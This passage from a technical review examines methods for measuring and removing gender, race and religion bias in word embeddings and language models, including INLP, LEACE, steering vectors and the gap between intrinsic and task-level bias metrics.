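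The overall strength is the average of s over the 10% of examples with the most bias. Even random variation would therefore give a positive score, so a score of zero is not a realistic target. A second measure, distance, is how much swapping the gender changes BERT's output for an unrelated continuation, again averaged over the most affected 10%.

The researchers also fine-tuned BERT on SNLI and tested it on 10,824 sentence pairs like those Dev and colleagues introduced, such as "The doctor prepared a pie" and "The woman prepared a pie". The fairness score multiplies the share of correct, neutral answers by the share of occupations for which the answer does not depend on gender. The score needs both parts because one edit at layer 12 made the answers independent of gender for 88% of occupations, but only 11% of the model's answers were correct.

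The table gives the best result at each level. The SNLI accuracy is for the model with the fairness score shown, but the best strength and distance often come from other models.

| Deepest edit | Strength (lower is better) | Distance (lower is better) | Fairness (higher is better) | SNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 0.705 | 0.038 | 0.889 |
| Sentence vector | 0.308 | 0.597 | 0.123 | 0.846 |
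| Layer 12 | 0.288 | 0.532 | 0.137 | 0.868 |
| Layer 11 | 0.247 | 0.449 | 0.649 | 0.837 |
| Layer 11 and its attention | 0.194 | 0.368 | 0.412 | 0.848 |

Editing only the sentence vector left the strength of stereotypes unchanged. SentenceDebias, which Dawkins and colleagues ran separately, also had almost no effect, with a strength of 0.311 and a fairness of 0.038. The large improvement came at layer 11, which was also the first level at which they edited the vectors of ordinary words. Editing those vectors prevents layer 12 from copying the removed component from them into the CLS vector. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of editing earlier from that of editing more words.

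The model with the lowest strength, 0.194, had an SNLI accuracy of 0.671, down from 0.889 for the unedited model. The projections seem to have been applied after fine-tuning, so the model could not adapt to them as BERT did in Dev and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy held steady.

The fairness results also call for caution because the correct answer is always "neutral", so an edit could raise the score just by making BERT more likely to predict "neutral" for any input. The model with the highest fairness, 0.917, had an SNLI accuracy of 0.697 and a stereotype strength of 0.335, higher than the unedited model's stereotype strength.

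To exclude damaged models, Dawkins and colleagues set a limit of 5% on the loss of SNLI accuracy. The layer-11 model with a fairness of 0.649 slightly exceeds this limit, with a loss of 5.2 percentage points. Among models that clearly meet the limit, the best fairness in their full results is 0.32 for layer 11 and 0.53 when the edit includes attention. Their conclusion that editing attention doesn't further improve fairness therefore depends on how strictly one applies the limit. Their summary figure for attention is also 0.412, while the full results give 0.494 for the same settings.

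Across the 74 edited models, the unedited BERT and SentenceDebias, the rank correlation between stereotype strength and fairness was 0.04 (p = 0.73). Reducing stereotypes in BERT's next-sentence judgements therefore did not predict how fair its inferences would be. The model with a fairness of 0.649 still improved on the unedited BERT in both respects, with a stereotype strength of 0.266. Dawkins and colleagues recommend choosing the edit separately for each task, using examples of the bias one wants to reduce.

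In all 37 pairs of models that differed only in this setting, weighting the edit to the sentence vector kept SNLI accuracy higher, with an average of 0.814 compared with 0.756 without weighting. Weighting also mattered when two directions were removed at layer 11. Without it, removing both left stereotypes stronger than removing only one, which suggests that the second direction contained information BERT needed for other purposes.

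## Can gender be erased or steered with linear edits?

Bolukbasi and colleagues built their gender direction from ten word pairs, and Dawkins and colleagues built theirs from a few sentence pairs. A direction found this way can miss gender information that does not separate the two members of a pair. Researchers have therefore also learned directions from thousands of vectors, each labelled male or female, and removed whatever a linear classifier could use to predict the label. A related technique, steering, adds a direction to a model's vectors to change its output.

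### Removing one classifier after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. Its weights, scaled to length one, form a vector w.
2. Replace each vector x with x − (w·x)w. The new vectors lie in the nullspace of w, the set of all vectors whose dot product with w is zero, so this classifier can no longer tell them apart.
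3. Train another classifier on the new vectors and remove its direction too. Repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common label.

The subtraction is the same as in hard debiasing, but w comes from labels instead of word pairs.

For GloVe, Ravfogel and colleagues labelled the 7,500 words furthest towards *he*, the 7,500 furthest towards *she* and 7,500 roughly neutral words. For BERT, they used 393,423 online biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. They represented each biography by BERT's last-layer vector for the CLS token and trained a classifier to predict the profession from it.

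The bias measure for the biographies compares how often the classifier correctly identifies the profession of women and men who do the same job. If it correctly labels 90% of female nurses and 70% of male nurses, the gap for nurses is 0.2. The overall gap is the root mean square of these gaps over the 28 professions.

| | GloVe words | BERT biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of INLP | 35 | 300 |
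| Linear classifier's accuracy on gender | 100% → 49.3% | – |
| Neural network's accuracy on gender afterwards | 85.0% | – |
| Other information | Word similarity (correlation): 0.373 → 0.489 | Profession accuracy: 80.9% → 75.2% |
| Remaining bias | Professions' neighbours (correlation): 0.852 → 0.734 | Gap between women and men: 0.184 → 0.095 |

The initial accuracy in GloVe was 100% because the labels depend on a word's position along a single line. The drop to 49.3% is more informative, because it means linear classifiers could no longer recover those labels. K-means clusters, which had survived hard debiasing, also no longer matched the labels.

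A neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender from the edited GloVe vectors with 85.0% accuracy. A non-linear support vector machine, the type of classifier Gonen and Goldberg used, did no better than chance. One non-linear classifier's failure to recover gender therefore doesn't show that the information is gone. Ravfogel and colleagues report this kind of test only for GloVe, so their BERT results don't show how much gender information a neural network could still recover.

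Ten rounds of INLP, which learns the directions it removes, lowered the linear classifier's accuracy on GloVe to 54.4%, while removing the ten word-pair differences of Bolukbasi and colleagues lowered it only to 80.7%. The comparison may favour INLP because its classifier had three classes, including neutral. If it used one weight vector per class, ten rounds could have removed up to 30 directions.

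### When do linear classifiers fail?

INLP searches for directions by trial and error, but Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a much simpler condition is enough. Linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average vector. "Better" here means a lower average loss, and the result holds for any convex loss, meaning one for which the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average loss of the separate predictions. Logistic regression and support vector machines both minimise convex losses.

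Suppose first that the average vectors for women and men are equal. Because the loss is convex, replacing each prediction for a woman with the average prediction for women cannot raise the loss. Because the classifier is linear, that average prediction is also its prediction for the average of the women's vectors. The same holds for men. The two average predictions are therefore equal, so the classifier can do no better than one that makes the same prediction for everyone.

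If the averages differ, tilting the classifier slightly away from the best constant guess, along the difference between the averages, can lower the loss used in logistic regression. Belrose and colleagues show that the slope of this loss at the constant guess is proportional to the difference, so it is not zero.

The theorem limits a linear classifier's loss but not its accuracy. In an invented example, four men have the values 1, 1, 1 and −3 along some direction, and four women have −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both averages are zero, yet the rule "positive means male" is right for six of the eight people. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because the two errors are large enough to cancel the benefit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the related point that a linear score can still rank members of one group above members of the other more often than chance when the groups' averages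 are equal.

### One oblique projection

To erase a binary attribute, one only has to make the two average vectors equal. Let δ be the difference between them, μ the average of all the vectors and Σ their covariance matrix. For an invertible Σ, the LEACE edit is

x_new = x − s(x)δ, where s(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

The edit subtracts a multiple of δ from each vector, and the size of that multiple depends on the vector's component along another direction, Σ⁻¹δ, which is the one that linear discriminant analysis finds. This makes the projection oblique. An orthogonal projection would subtract the component along δ itself. Belrose and colleagues prove that, of all the edits of this general form that make the averages equal, LEACE changes the vectors least in mean squared distance.

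An example adapted from the LEACE paper shows how LEACE differs from orthogonal projection. Let each word have a topic value t, which is 1 for sport and −1 otherwise, and an unrelated gender value z, which is 1 for female and −1 for male. The word's vector is (t, t + z). The female average is (0, 1) and the male average is (0, −1), so the difference between them is δ = (0, 2). An orthogonal projection along δ leaves (t, 0), which needlessly removes t from the second coordinate along with z. LEACE removes only z and leaves (t, t).

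INLP does worse here. The best gender classifier subtracts the first coordinate from the second, which gives exactly z, so its weights point along (−1, 1). After INLP removes that direction, each word's remaining component is proportional to 2t + z. The female average is still higher than the male average, so INLP needs a second round, which removes the only remaining direction and erases the topic along with gender.

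### Does gender occupy hundreds of directions?

Ravfogel and colleagues took the many rounds that INLP needed as evidence that the gender subspace spans "dozens to hundreds" of directions. This does not follow, because in the example above INLP needed two directions where LEACE needed one for the same vectors. A classifier's weights usually differ from δ because they also compensate for other variation in the data, so removing the direction they define leaves part of the difference between the averages.

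Experiments on real embeddings support this. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah et al. (2022) repeated the INLP gender experiments but replaced the 35 rounds with a single orthogonal projection along δ. The single projection prevented linear classification about as well as INLP and changed words' nearest neighbours less. INLP gave better WEAT results, but most of its additional effects appeared after linear classifiers had failed. Haghighatkhah et al. therefore doubt that the later rounds removed subtler forms of gender bias.

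The contrast is larger for attributes with many classes. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech labels from BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 of its 768 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. After INLP, a classifier could still predict the labels better than chance. The two methods also lead to different conclusions about where BERT relies on this information, since INLP damaged its word predictions most when applied at layer 6 and LEACE when applied at layer 11.

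LEACE's removal of a single direction is not evidence that gender is one-dimensional. The averages of two classes always differ along one line, so a binary label never requires removing more than one direction. With 18 classes, the maximum is 17. The number of directions an erasure method removes therefore depends on the method and the number of labels as well as the structure of the space. Non-linear classifiers may still detect gender in what remains.

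### Gender within each profession

Belrose and colleagues also tested LEACE on BERT's vectors for the biographies. After the edit, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance. Profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the profession classifier on the edited vectors, its accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. Retraining undid most of the improvement in fairness, even though linear classifiers still could not predict gender across the dataset.

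This may be because LEACE equalises the average representations of all women and all men, while the gap compares women and men in the same profession. Suppose 80% of the women are nurses and the rest are surgeons, with the proportions reversed for men. Let one coordinate be 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, and another record gender exactly. The profession coordinate averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men, even though it doesn't distinguish between women and men in the same job.

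LEACE removes the 0.6 difference by lowering this coordinate by 0.3 for every woman and raising it by 0.3 for every man. Female nurses are now at 0.7 and male nurses at 1.3. The averages for all women and all men are both 0.5, but the edit has created a gender difference among nurses that did not exist before. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasure across a whole dataset from erasure within each category of the task.

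In the biography experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 rounds of INLP to remove gender within professions, which is a harder goal than the one LEACE guarantees. Each round therefore trained its gender classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. Their general procedure includes retraining the final classifier, so their remaining gap of 0.095 is probably more comparable to LEACE's 0.158 than to its 0.084. INLP's gap is smaller than 0.158, but it lost more profession accuracy than LEACE did, at 5.7 points.

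### Other data and later layers

The guarantee covers only the vectors used to compute the averages. After the edit, the averages should be nearly equal on new biographies from the same source, but they may not be on other kinds of text, such as job advertisements. An edit fitted to one layer also gives little assurance about the next, because a BERT layer is nonlinear and can create a difference between the averages from information that no linear classifier could detect.

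Belrose and colleagues use a method called concept scrubbing, in which they fit LEACE at the first layer, edit the vectors, pass them to the next layer and fit a new edit there. Fitting every edit to the original model and applying them all together could fail because each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive. Bhardwaj and colleagues had earlier removed gender from BERT in a similar sequence, but they used principal components instead of differences between averages.

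The published test of scrubbing removed information about parts of speech, not gender. It raised LLaMA-7B's average prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces left the loss at 0.69. Scrubbing with orthogonal projections, a cruder edit, raised it to 3.24, which would have made the model seem to depend much more on this information. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on narrower concepts.

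### Non-linear erasure

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, try to remove gender from non-linear classifiers as well. They train two small neural networks: an encoder e, which turns a model's vector x into a code, and a decoder d, which reconstructs x from the code and the gender label c. Training minimises

|x − d(e(x), c)|² + λ · HSIC(e(x), c)

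HSIC measures statistical dependence, and with suitable settings it is zero only if the code and the label are independent. The decoder receives the gender label separately, so the code only has to preserve everything else. Giving the decoder the opposite label produces a version of x with the gender changed.

Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction and perfect independence together remove gender completely and preserve all other information. The proof assumes that this other information is independent of gender. Biographies violate this assumption because professions differ in their share of women. In a simulation, information that overlapped with the erased label was gradually lost as the violation grew stronger.

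On BERT's biography vectors, a neural network with five hidden layers recovered gender from the code with about 56% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing "male". Profession accuracy was about 74%, compared with 56% to 61% for the best earlier method at the same level of erasure, depending on whether that method used profession labels. Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs for every method, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

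### Moving the output without erasing gender

Simai and colleagues also compared ways of changing gender in Llama-2-7B. They added a fixed cue to the end of each biography and edited the model's final vector, from which it predicts the next word. Activation addition adds a fixed direction to this vector. Mean matching shifts one gender's vectors so that their average matches the other's, and MiMiC also matches the covariance.

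The first results column shows how often the model assigned higher probability to words of the target gender than to words of the original gender after the edit. The other two columns show the accuracy of new classifiers trained on the edited vectors.

| Edit | Target gender preferred | Profession recovered | Original gender recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.2% | 78.1% |
| Mean matching | 81.4% | 56.2% | 93.8% |
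| Activation addition | 92.6% | 56.2% | 99.3% |
| MiMiC | 90.2% | 54.4% | 89.1% |
| Encoder and decoder | 99.2% | 49.5% | 63.3% |

Activation addition usually changed the predicted gender, but it made the original gender easier to recover. Adding the same vector to every biography could not have this effect, because it would leave the differences between biographies unchanged. The edit must therefore have depended on the original gender and added information about it, so the 99.3% figure does not show that this much gender information was present before the edit.

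The encoder and decoder changed the prediction most often and removed some of the original gender information, but they lowered profession accuracy by 6.7 percentage points. A recovery rate of 63.3% is still well above chance if the two genders are about equally common, so the erasure was incomplete.

These results concern the next word after a single edit. When Simai and colleagues repeated the edit at every step while the model wrote 40 tokens, the reconstruction errors accumulated and perplexity rose from 2.28 to 8.97. They fixed this by keeping the original vector h and adding only the difference between the decoder's outputs for the two labels:

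h_new = h + β[d(e(h), target) − d(e(h), original)]

With β = 1, the generated texts contained 39 words of the target gender and none of the original one, with a perplexity of 2.46. Activation addition, a simple linear edit, gave 32 target-gender words and 3 original-gender words, with a perplexity of 2.36. The counts were already 27 and 13 without any edit, so the advantage over activation addition was small. Simai and colleagues do not report how easily classifiers could recover the original gender after the modified edit. That edit keeps h, so it may also keep much of the information about the original gender.

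The linear methods also did well on classifiers that were trained before the edit and kept fixed. On BERT's biography vectors, mean matching changed the gender classifier's prediction in 99.97% of cases, and the encoder and decoder changed it in 99.92%. Profession accuracy was about 78.2% for both. A linear shift can therefore control a fixed classifier even when a new classifier could still recover the original gender.

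### Steering at different depths of a search model

The effect of steering also depends on where one applies it. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, studied models that turn search queries and documents into vectors and rank the documents by dot product. They used 118 gender-neutral queries and documents in male, female and neutral versions that were otherwise identical. An unbiased model should give all three versions the same score.

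The researchers ran each model on two versions of a document and copied internal vectors from one run into the other to find where the differences in score arise. If copying a vector changes the score, the difference passes through that point. In all five models tested, the difference began in the input vectors of the gendered words. In most of them, a few attention heads (parallel units within a layer that copy information between positions) in the last layers then carried it to the final document vector.

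Chen and colleagues steered the models by adding multiples of the average difference between versions, with coefficients from −5 to 5, on a random set of 100 documents. In the model whose results they show in detail, the two places responded differently:

| Where they added the direction | Effect on the scores of male and female versions |
|---|---|
| Input vectors | The gap shrank, whichever sign the coefficient had |
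| Late attention heads | A coefficient of 5 favoured female versions, and −5 favoured male ones |

Only the late heads gave directional control. If the edit at the input controlled gender, it should favour women in one direction and men in the other, so the shrinking gap may have another cause. Adding any large vector to both versions could make them look more alike, much as a shared offset reduces differences between cosines. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the edit may just act as noise. Adding random vectors of the same length would help settle the question.

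Another drawback of steering the late heads is that they also respond to words that the document shares with the query. Disabling them generally narrowed the score gap between gendered and neutral versions of a document, but not for the pairs with the largest gaps. In those pairs, the neutral word also appeared in the query, such as *partner* in "when is a partner too tall?". Steering along a gender direction taken from these heads may therefore also change how well the model matches documents to queries.

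### When is steering unreliable?

A direction that works on average can still fail on individual inputs. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for properties of the vectors that predict how reliably steering works. Braun used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, not about gender. For each set, Braun made a steering vector by averaging the differences between the model's internal vectors for examples that show a behaviour and examples that do not.

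Steering tended to be more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, as measured by their cosine similarity. If they point in many directions, their average represents few of the examples well. Steering also tended to be more reliable when the two kinds of example separated cleanly along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. However, the evidence is a correlation across question sets, and a vaguely defined behaviour could produce both scattered differences and weak steering.

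Braun also built steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, so steering a behaviour successfully does not show that its direction is unique. Different sentences could likewise give different gender directions that all change the output.

Both predictors are easy to calculate for gender before steering a model. A related measure of agreement, the share of variance explained by the first component of the pair differences, was lower in the large language models that An and colleagues tested than in word2vec. If Braun's result extends to gender, steering those models with a vector built from their pair differences may be less reliable than the clear first component in word2vec would suggest.

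## Do race, religion and other groups behave like gender?

Most of the directions, tests and edits described so far concern gender, which suits them unusually well. English has many word pairs that differ in gender and little else, such as *he* and *she* or *uncle* and *aunt*, and most studies treat gender as having only two groups.

### Why gender is the easy case

No English pronoun or family word changes with a person's race. *Black* and *white* are also colours, and pairing them leaves out every other group. Researchers therefore often use first names as stand-ins for race.

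Religion has closer counterparts, but they come in sets of three or more. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models* (2021) defines a religion subspace using six sets, including *synagogue*/*church*/*mosque* and *rabbi*/*priest*/*imam*. The words in a set can differ in more than religion. Catholic priests, for example, usually cannot marry, but rabbis and imams can.

To find nationality and religion directions in GloVe, Dev and colleagues used lists of eight nationality words and eight words for religious believers instead of matched sets. They kept the first principal component for nationality and the first two for religion, and found these directions "not quite as simple to work with" as the gender direction. Without matched sets, the components can reflect anything that distinguishes the words on a list, including how common they are.

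The choice of list also affects the result. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), which repeats an earlier study of such lists, reports that lists different papers had used for the same social category gave highly inconsistent bias measurements.

### A subspace for three or more groups

Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, extended hard debiasing to more than two groups. Each defining set Dᵢ contains one word per group, and its mean is

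μᵢ = (1/|Dᵢ|) Σ w, summed over the words w in Dᵢ

The method subtracts μᵢ from the vector of every word in the set, pools the results from all the sets, and applies principal component analysis. The first k components span the bias subspace. When each set has two words, this is the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues.

As an invented example, let *church* = (2, 0, 3), *mosque* = (−1, 1, 3) and *synagogue* = (−1, −1, 3). Their mean is (0, 0, 3), which represents what the three words share. Subtracting it leaves (2, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0). The first principal component lies along the first axis, accounts for 75% of the variation and separates *church* from the other two words. The second accounts for the remaining 25% and separates *mosque* from *synagogue*.

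One direction is therefore not enough here. Neutralising a word at (0, 1, 3) against the first component alone leaves it closer to *mosque* than to *synagogue*. Equalising with one component places every word in the set at one end of the line or the other, so at least two of any three words end up with identical vectors. In general, n groups can need up to n − 1 directions. Manzini and colleagues also note that the two ends of a gender direction stand for male and female, but a line has too few ends to represent three groups this way.

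They trained word2vec on about 56 million sentences by US Reddit users. To measure bias, they averaged the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between group words such as *church* and *mosque* and attribute words such as *violent* and *liberal*. The table converts their results to average cosines, so lower values count as less biased.

| Groups | Original | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
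| Gender | 0.377 | 0.300 | 0.253 |
| Race | 0.108 | 0.075 | 0.015 |
| Religion | 0.141 | 0.066 | 0.106 |

All six reductions were significant at the 0.05 level, and Manzini and colleagues conclude that the method reduces bias for several groups. But the measure averages over the groups instead of comparing them, a flaw that Bommasani and Liang later pointed out in its gender version. If *violent* had cosines of 0.5, −0.5 and 0 with the three religions, the average would be zero. The table cannot show whether any group was treated differently from another, or whether race was less biased than gender to begin with.

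Manzini and colleagues also compared groups more directly by repeating Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour test for each religion, using a profession's 100 nearest neighbours. For *muslim*, the correlation fell from 0.858 to 0.774 after they removed one component and to 0.715 after they removed two. For *jew*, it rose from 0.767 to 0.795 and then fell to 0.718. Removing a third component changed little, as expected with three groups. The neighbourhood pattern thus persisted after the projection, as it had for gender.

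### What a name tells a model besides race

Most race tests for contextual models compare first names. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, examined how else the names of different groups differ. They labelled 3,757 American first names by the race that most people with the name identified as, and by the sex of most babies given the name in 1990. They studied these names in BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet. The table gives the number of names in each group, their median count in Wikipedia, and the share that BERT keeps whole instead of splitting into pieces.

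| Group | Names | Median count | Kept whole by BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,216 | 28,455 | 61.9% |
| Black men | 32 | 21,857 | 56.3% |
| Asian men | 263 | 10,102 | 33.1% |
| Hispanic men | 243 | 8,384 | 32.9% |
| White women | 1,621 | 5,968 | 30.8% |
| Asian women | 156 | 5,660 | 21.8% |
| Hispanic women | 189 | 3,372 | 12.2% |
| Black women | 37 | 1,566 | 8.1% |

Gender matters here as well as race, because the Black men's names are more than three times as common as the white women's. The two Black groups are very small, so their figures could change a lot with a different list of names.

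Common names were more likely to stay whole in all four models, with rank correlations from 0.630 in T5 to 0.835 in BERT. The paper says every model keeps white men's names whole most often, but its GPT-2 figures are 53.5% for white men's names and 54.1% for Black women's. The 54.1% may be a misprint for 5.4%, which would be two of the 37 names.

Wolfe and Caliskan measured how much context changes a name's vector by taking 1,000 Reddit sentences containing *Taylor* and replacing it with each of the other names. Rarer names had higher self-similarity, a measure from Ethayarajh, in every model and layer examined, with correlations between −0.523 and −0.763, so context changes their vectors less than those of common names.

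Wolfe and Caliskan interpreted this as overfitting, meaning that the models had tied rare names too closely to the few contexts they had appeared in. Their main evidence was a second result, that rare names moved further from their input vectors. Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported that a coding error had produced this second result and that the corrected code showed no significant correlation. This removes the main evidence for overfitting, but the erratum does not mention the results on splitting and self-similarity.

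Frequency also correlated with measured bias in BERT. Among non-white names, rarer ones were more strongly associated with unpleasantness. The correlation between frequency and pleasantness was 0.492 with lists of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words but −0.021 with lists of eight words, so the result is fragile. It is also unclear which names the result covers. Only 69 of the dataset's 920 non-white names are Black, and the reported p-value of 10⁻¹⁶⁷ would require about three times as many names as the full 920. Among women's names, by contrast, common ones had the stronger association with family.

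### What this means for race tests

A test that compares white and Black names may also be comparing common names with rare ones, and names embedded whole with names averaged from several pieces. As the uneven offset example showed, such differences alone can reverse a cosine score. The problem is probably worst in tests of intersecting groups, which compare white men's names, the most common in the table, with Black women's, the rarest. Tan and Celis and the CEAT study found some of their largest gaps in these tests. Frequency might also help explain why eight of the twelve associations that lost significance after whitening were racial.

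One remedy is to compare names that match in frequency and number of tokens. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) partly does this with 5,748 names. Models still treated demographic groups differently when their names had the same number of tokens, so splitting doesn't fully explain the racial differences. Splitting also has a separate effect, because models treated split and unsplit names differently within the same group.

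Splitting names into pieces may matter less in newer models. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models chose between two names, and the number of pieces seemed to have no effect. The order of the names mattered most, followed by gender, age, popularity and race, so popularity remains a possible confounder.

### Reducing one bias and measuring the others

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) built directions for gender, race, religion and profession in ten language models with one to seven billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. They used pairs of contrasting phrases, such as "Black person" and "White person" for race. They averaged the last layer's vectors over all tokens in each phrase, subtracted one average from the other in each pair, and took the first principal component of the differences.

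They projected out this direction in two ways. They also tried two methods that do not use it: BiasEdit, which changes some of the model's parameters, and instructing the model to avoid stereotypes. Each method targeted one of the four biases at a time, which gave 160 runs. The table shows how often the StereoSet stereotype score for the targeted bias fell. StereoSet was the only benchmark they used.

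| Method | Runs in which the targeted score fell |
|---|---|
| Projection at the next-to-last layer | 35.0% |
| Projection at the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 45.0% |
| BiasEdit | 72.5% |

Neither projection did better than an edit that moved scores at random, which would lower them about half the time. One reason may be that the researchers computed the directions at the last layer but also removed them from earlier ones, where the same information may lie along other directions. A single Black–white direction is also a poor match for StereoSet's race questions, which include other groups, such as Hispanic people. BiasEdit's success calls for some caution because the method trains on StereoSet examples. Meade and colleagues had also found that debiasing worked less consistently for race and religion than for gender.

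The headline results use a combined score, ICAT:

ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

A perfect model has a language modelling score (LMS) of 100, a stereotype score (SS) of 50 and an ICAT of 100. The ICAT for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of runs. For the three biases that a run did not target, it worsened significantly in 31.5% of the 480 measurements.

The second figure doesn't measure how often reducing one bias increased another, because it includes runs that failed to reduce the targeted bias, and because ICAT can fall when the model gets worse at language. For example, with SS fixed at 60, a drop in LMS from 90 to 80 lowers ICAT from 72 to 64. Chand and colleagues also plotted the stereotype scores alone and say that a reduction in one bias frequently came with an increase in another, but they don't give a proportion.

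### Overlapping directions or overlapping effects?

Chand and colleagues explain the side effects by arguing that models represent gender, race and religion in overlapping subspaces. But they infer this from benchmark scores rather than from the angles between their four directions. Two of their methods don't use directions, so side effects from those methods cannot show that the directions overlap.

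General damage to the model could explain much of the pattern. Targeting race lowered the ICAT for profession by 3.20 points on average, and targeting profession itself lowered it by 3.16. If the edits had mainly affected the bias they targeted, these two drops should differ. Religion had both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations when other biases were the target. Chand and colleagues take this as a sign of entanglement, but add that the small number of examples could also be responsible. StereoSet has only 78 examples for religion, so a single changed answer moves the score by 1.3 points.

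Comparing against random directions would help separate these explanations. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) makes this comparison for steering on BBQ, a set of questions about social groups. Steering with the age direction lowered the rate of stereotyped answers by 0.030, while random directions of the same length changed it by 0.002 on average. The effect of the religion direction could not be distinguished from that of a random one (p = 0.20).

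*Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering* (2024) reports a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between the steering vectors for gender bias and racial bias in the chat version of Llama 2 7B. The racial vector could also elicit gender and religious bias. The similarity was much lower in the base model, before chat training. However, these vectors steer the model towards biased answers, whereas a gender direction runs from male to female words. A model could have one direction for giving stereotyped answers and still represent each group separately.

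Studies of individual units inside newer models also find overlap between groups, and this overlap can be helpful. In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026), strengthening neurons identified using questions about race also reduced gender bias, and strengthening those identified using questions about gender reduced religious bias. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that debiasing BERT-type models for gender and race improved their scores for nationality, religion and physical appearance. Debiasing for one group can therefore reduce or increase bias for others, and which happens seems to depend on the method.

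Race may also be harder to reduce to one direction. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) finds that language models spread race and ethnicity over many internal units, which represent several distinct facets instead of a single concept. A linear edit can still work on a particular task. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) neutralised directions correlated with race and gender while models screened job candidates. The edit reduced differences in interview rates between groups from as much as 12% to usually below 1% and always below 2.5%, for race as well as gender.

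Social biases as a whole may be less distinct inside models than other kinds of bias. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the internal vectors of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to distinguish prompts that encouraged a bias from prompts that discouraged it. The classifiers were 93.9% accurate for social biases and 98.2% to 99.8% accurate for three other families, such as errors in judging probability. However, they separated two ways of wording a prompt, so the gap is weak evidence of how clearly the models represent race or religion themselves.

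## Do bias scores in the vectors predict biased behaviour?

Direct bias, WEAT and the tests derived from them measure intrinsic bias, which is bias in a model's vectors or word predictions. Extrinsic bias is bias in a system that performs a task. For example, a hate speech detector might make more errors on tweets about women. An intrinsic score can predict biased behaviour only if it rises and falls with extrinsic bias.

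### The same task with GloVe and with ELMo

Zhao and colleagues compared a static and a contextual embedding on coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person. They tested both on the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences of WinoBias. Half of these sentences require the reader to identify the pronoun's referent from meaning alone, while syntax also helps in the other half. For example, in "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", *him* cannot refer to the secretary.

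The table gives F1 scores for the sentences where meaning alone decides, followed by the gap for the sentences with syntactic help.

| System | Stereotyped | Anti-stereotyped | Gap | Gap with syntactic help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 | 13.5 |
| GloVe and ELMo | 79.1 | 49.5 | 29.6 | 7.1 |
| GloVe and ELMo, augmented training data | 65.9 | 64.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| GloVe and ELMo, averaged inputs | 71.7 | 60.6 | 11.1 | 1.1 |

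Where the answer depends on meaning alone, adding ELMo improved scores only on the stereotyped sentences. Where syntax also helps, scores improved most on the anti-stereotyped sentences, from 75.2 to 85.9, and the gap between the two types roughly halved. ELMo may have made the system better at using syntax, and so less reliant on stereotypes when syntax could help.

The paper's introduction describes the disparity with ELMo as nearly 30% higher than with GloVe. The table shows a gap of 29.6 points for ELMo, only 3 points (11%) larger than GloVe's. That difference may not come from ELMo, because the ELMo system used a newer version of the coreference model. Still, ELMo scored lower than word2vec on direct bias and clustering, but there was no matching drop in biased behaviour on the harder sentences.

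The last two rows of the table show remedies. Data augmentation adds a gender-swapped copy of the training text and retrains the coreference system. Averaging replaces each ELMo vector with the mean of the vectors from the original sentence and a gender-swapped copy, without changing the system. The better of two versions still left a gap of 11.1 points.

Data augmentation reduced the gap from 29.6 points to 1.0 without changing ELMo, so a bias score computed from ELMo's vectors would be the same before and after. At best, such a score can predict task bias when the training data for the task stay the same.

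### Correlations across many models

Testing whether intrinsic scores track task bias requires many models with different amounts of bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, produced them by making word2vec and fastText embeddings more or less biased. One method removed some of the stereotyped or anti-stereotyped sentences from the training text. The other, Attract-Repel, moved chosen pairs of words, such as *she* and *housekeeper*, closer together or further apart. They avoided hard debiasing because it leaves words' neighbours in place, so it might lower the WEAT score without affecting the task.

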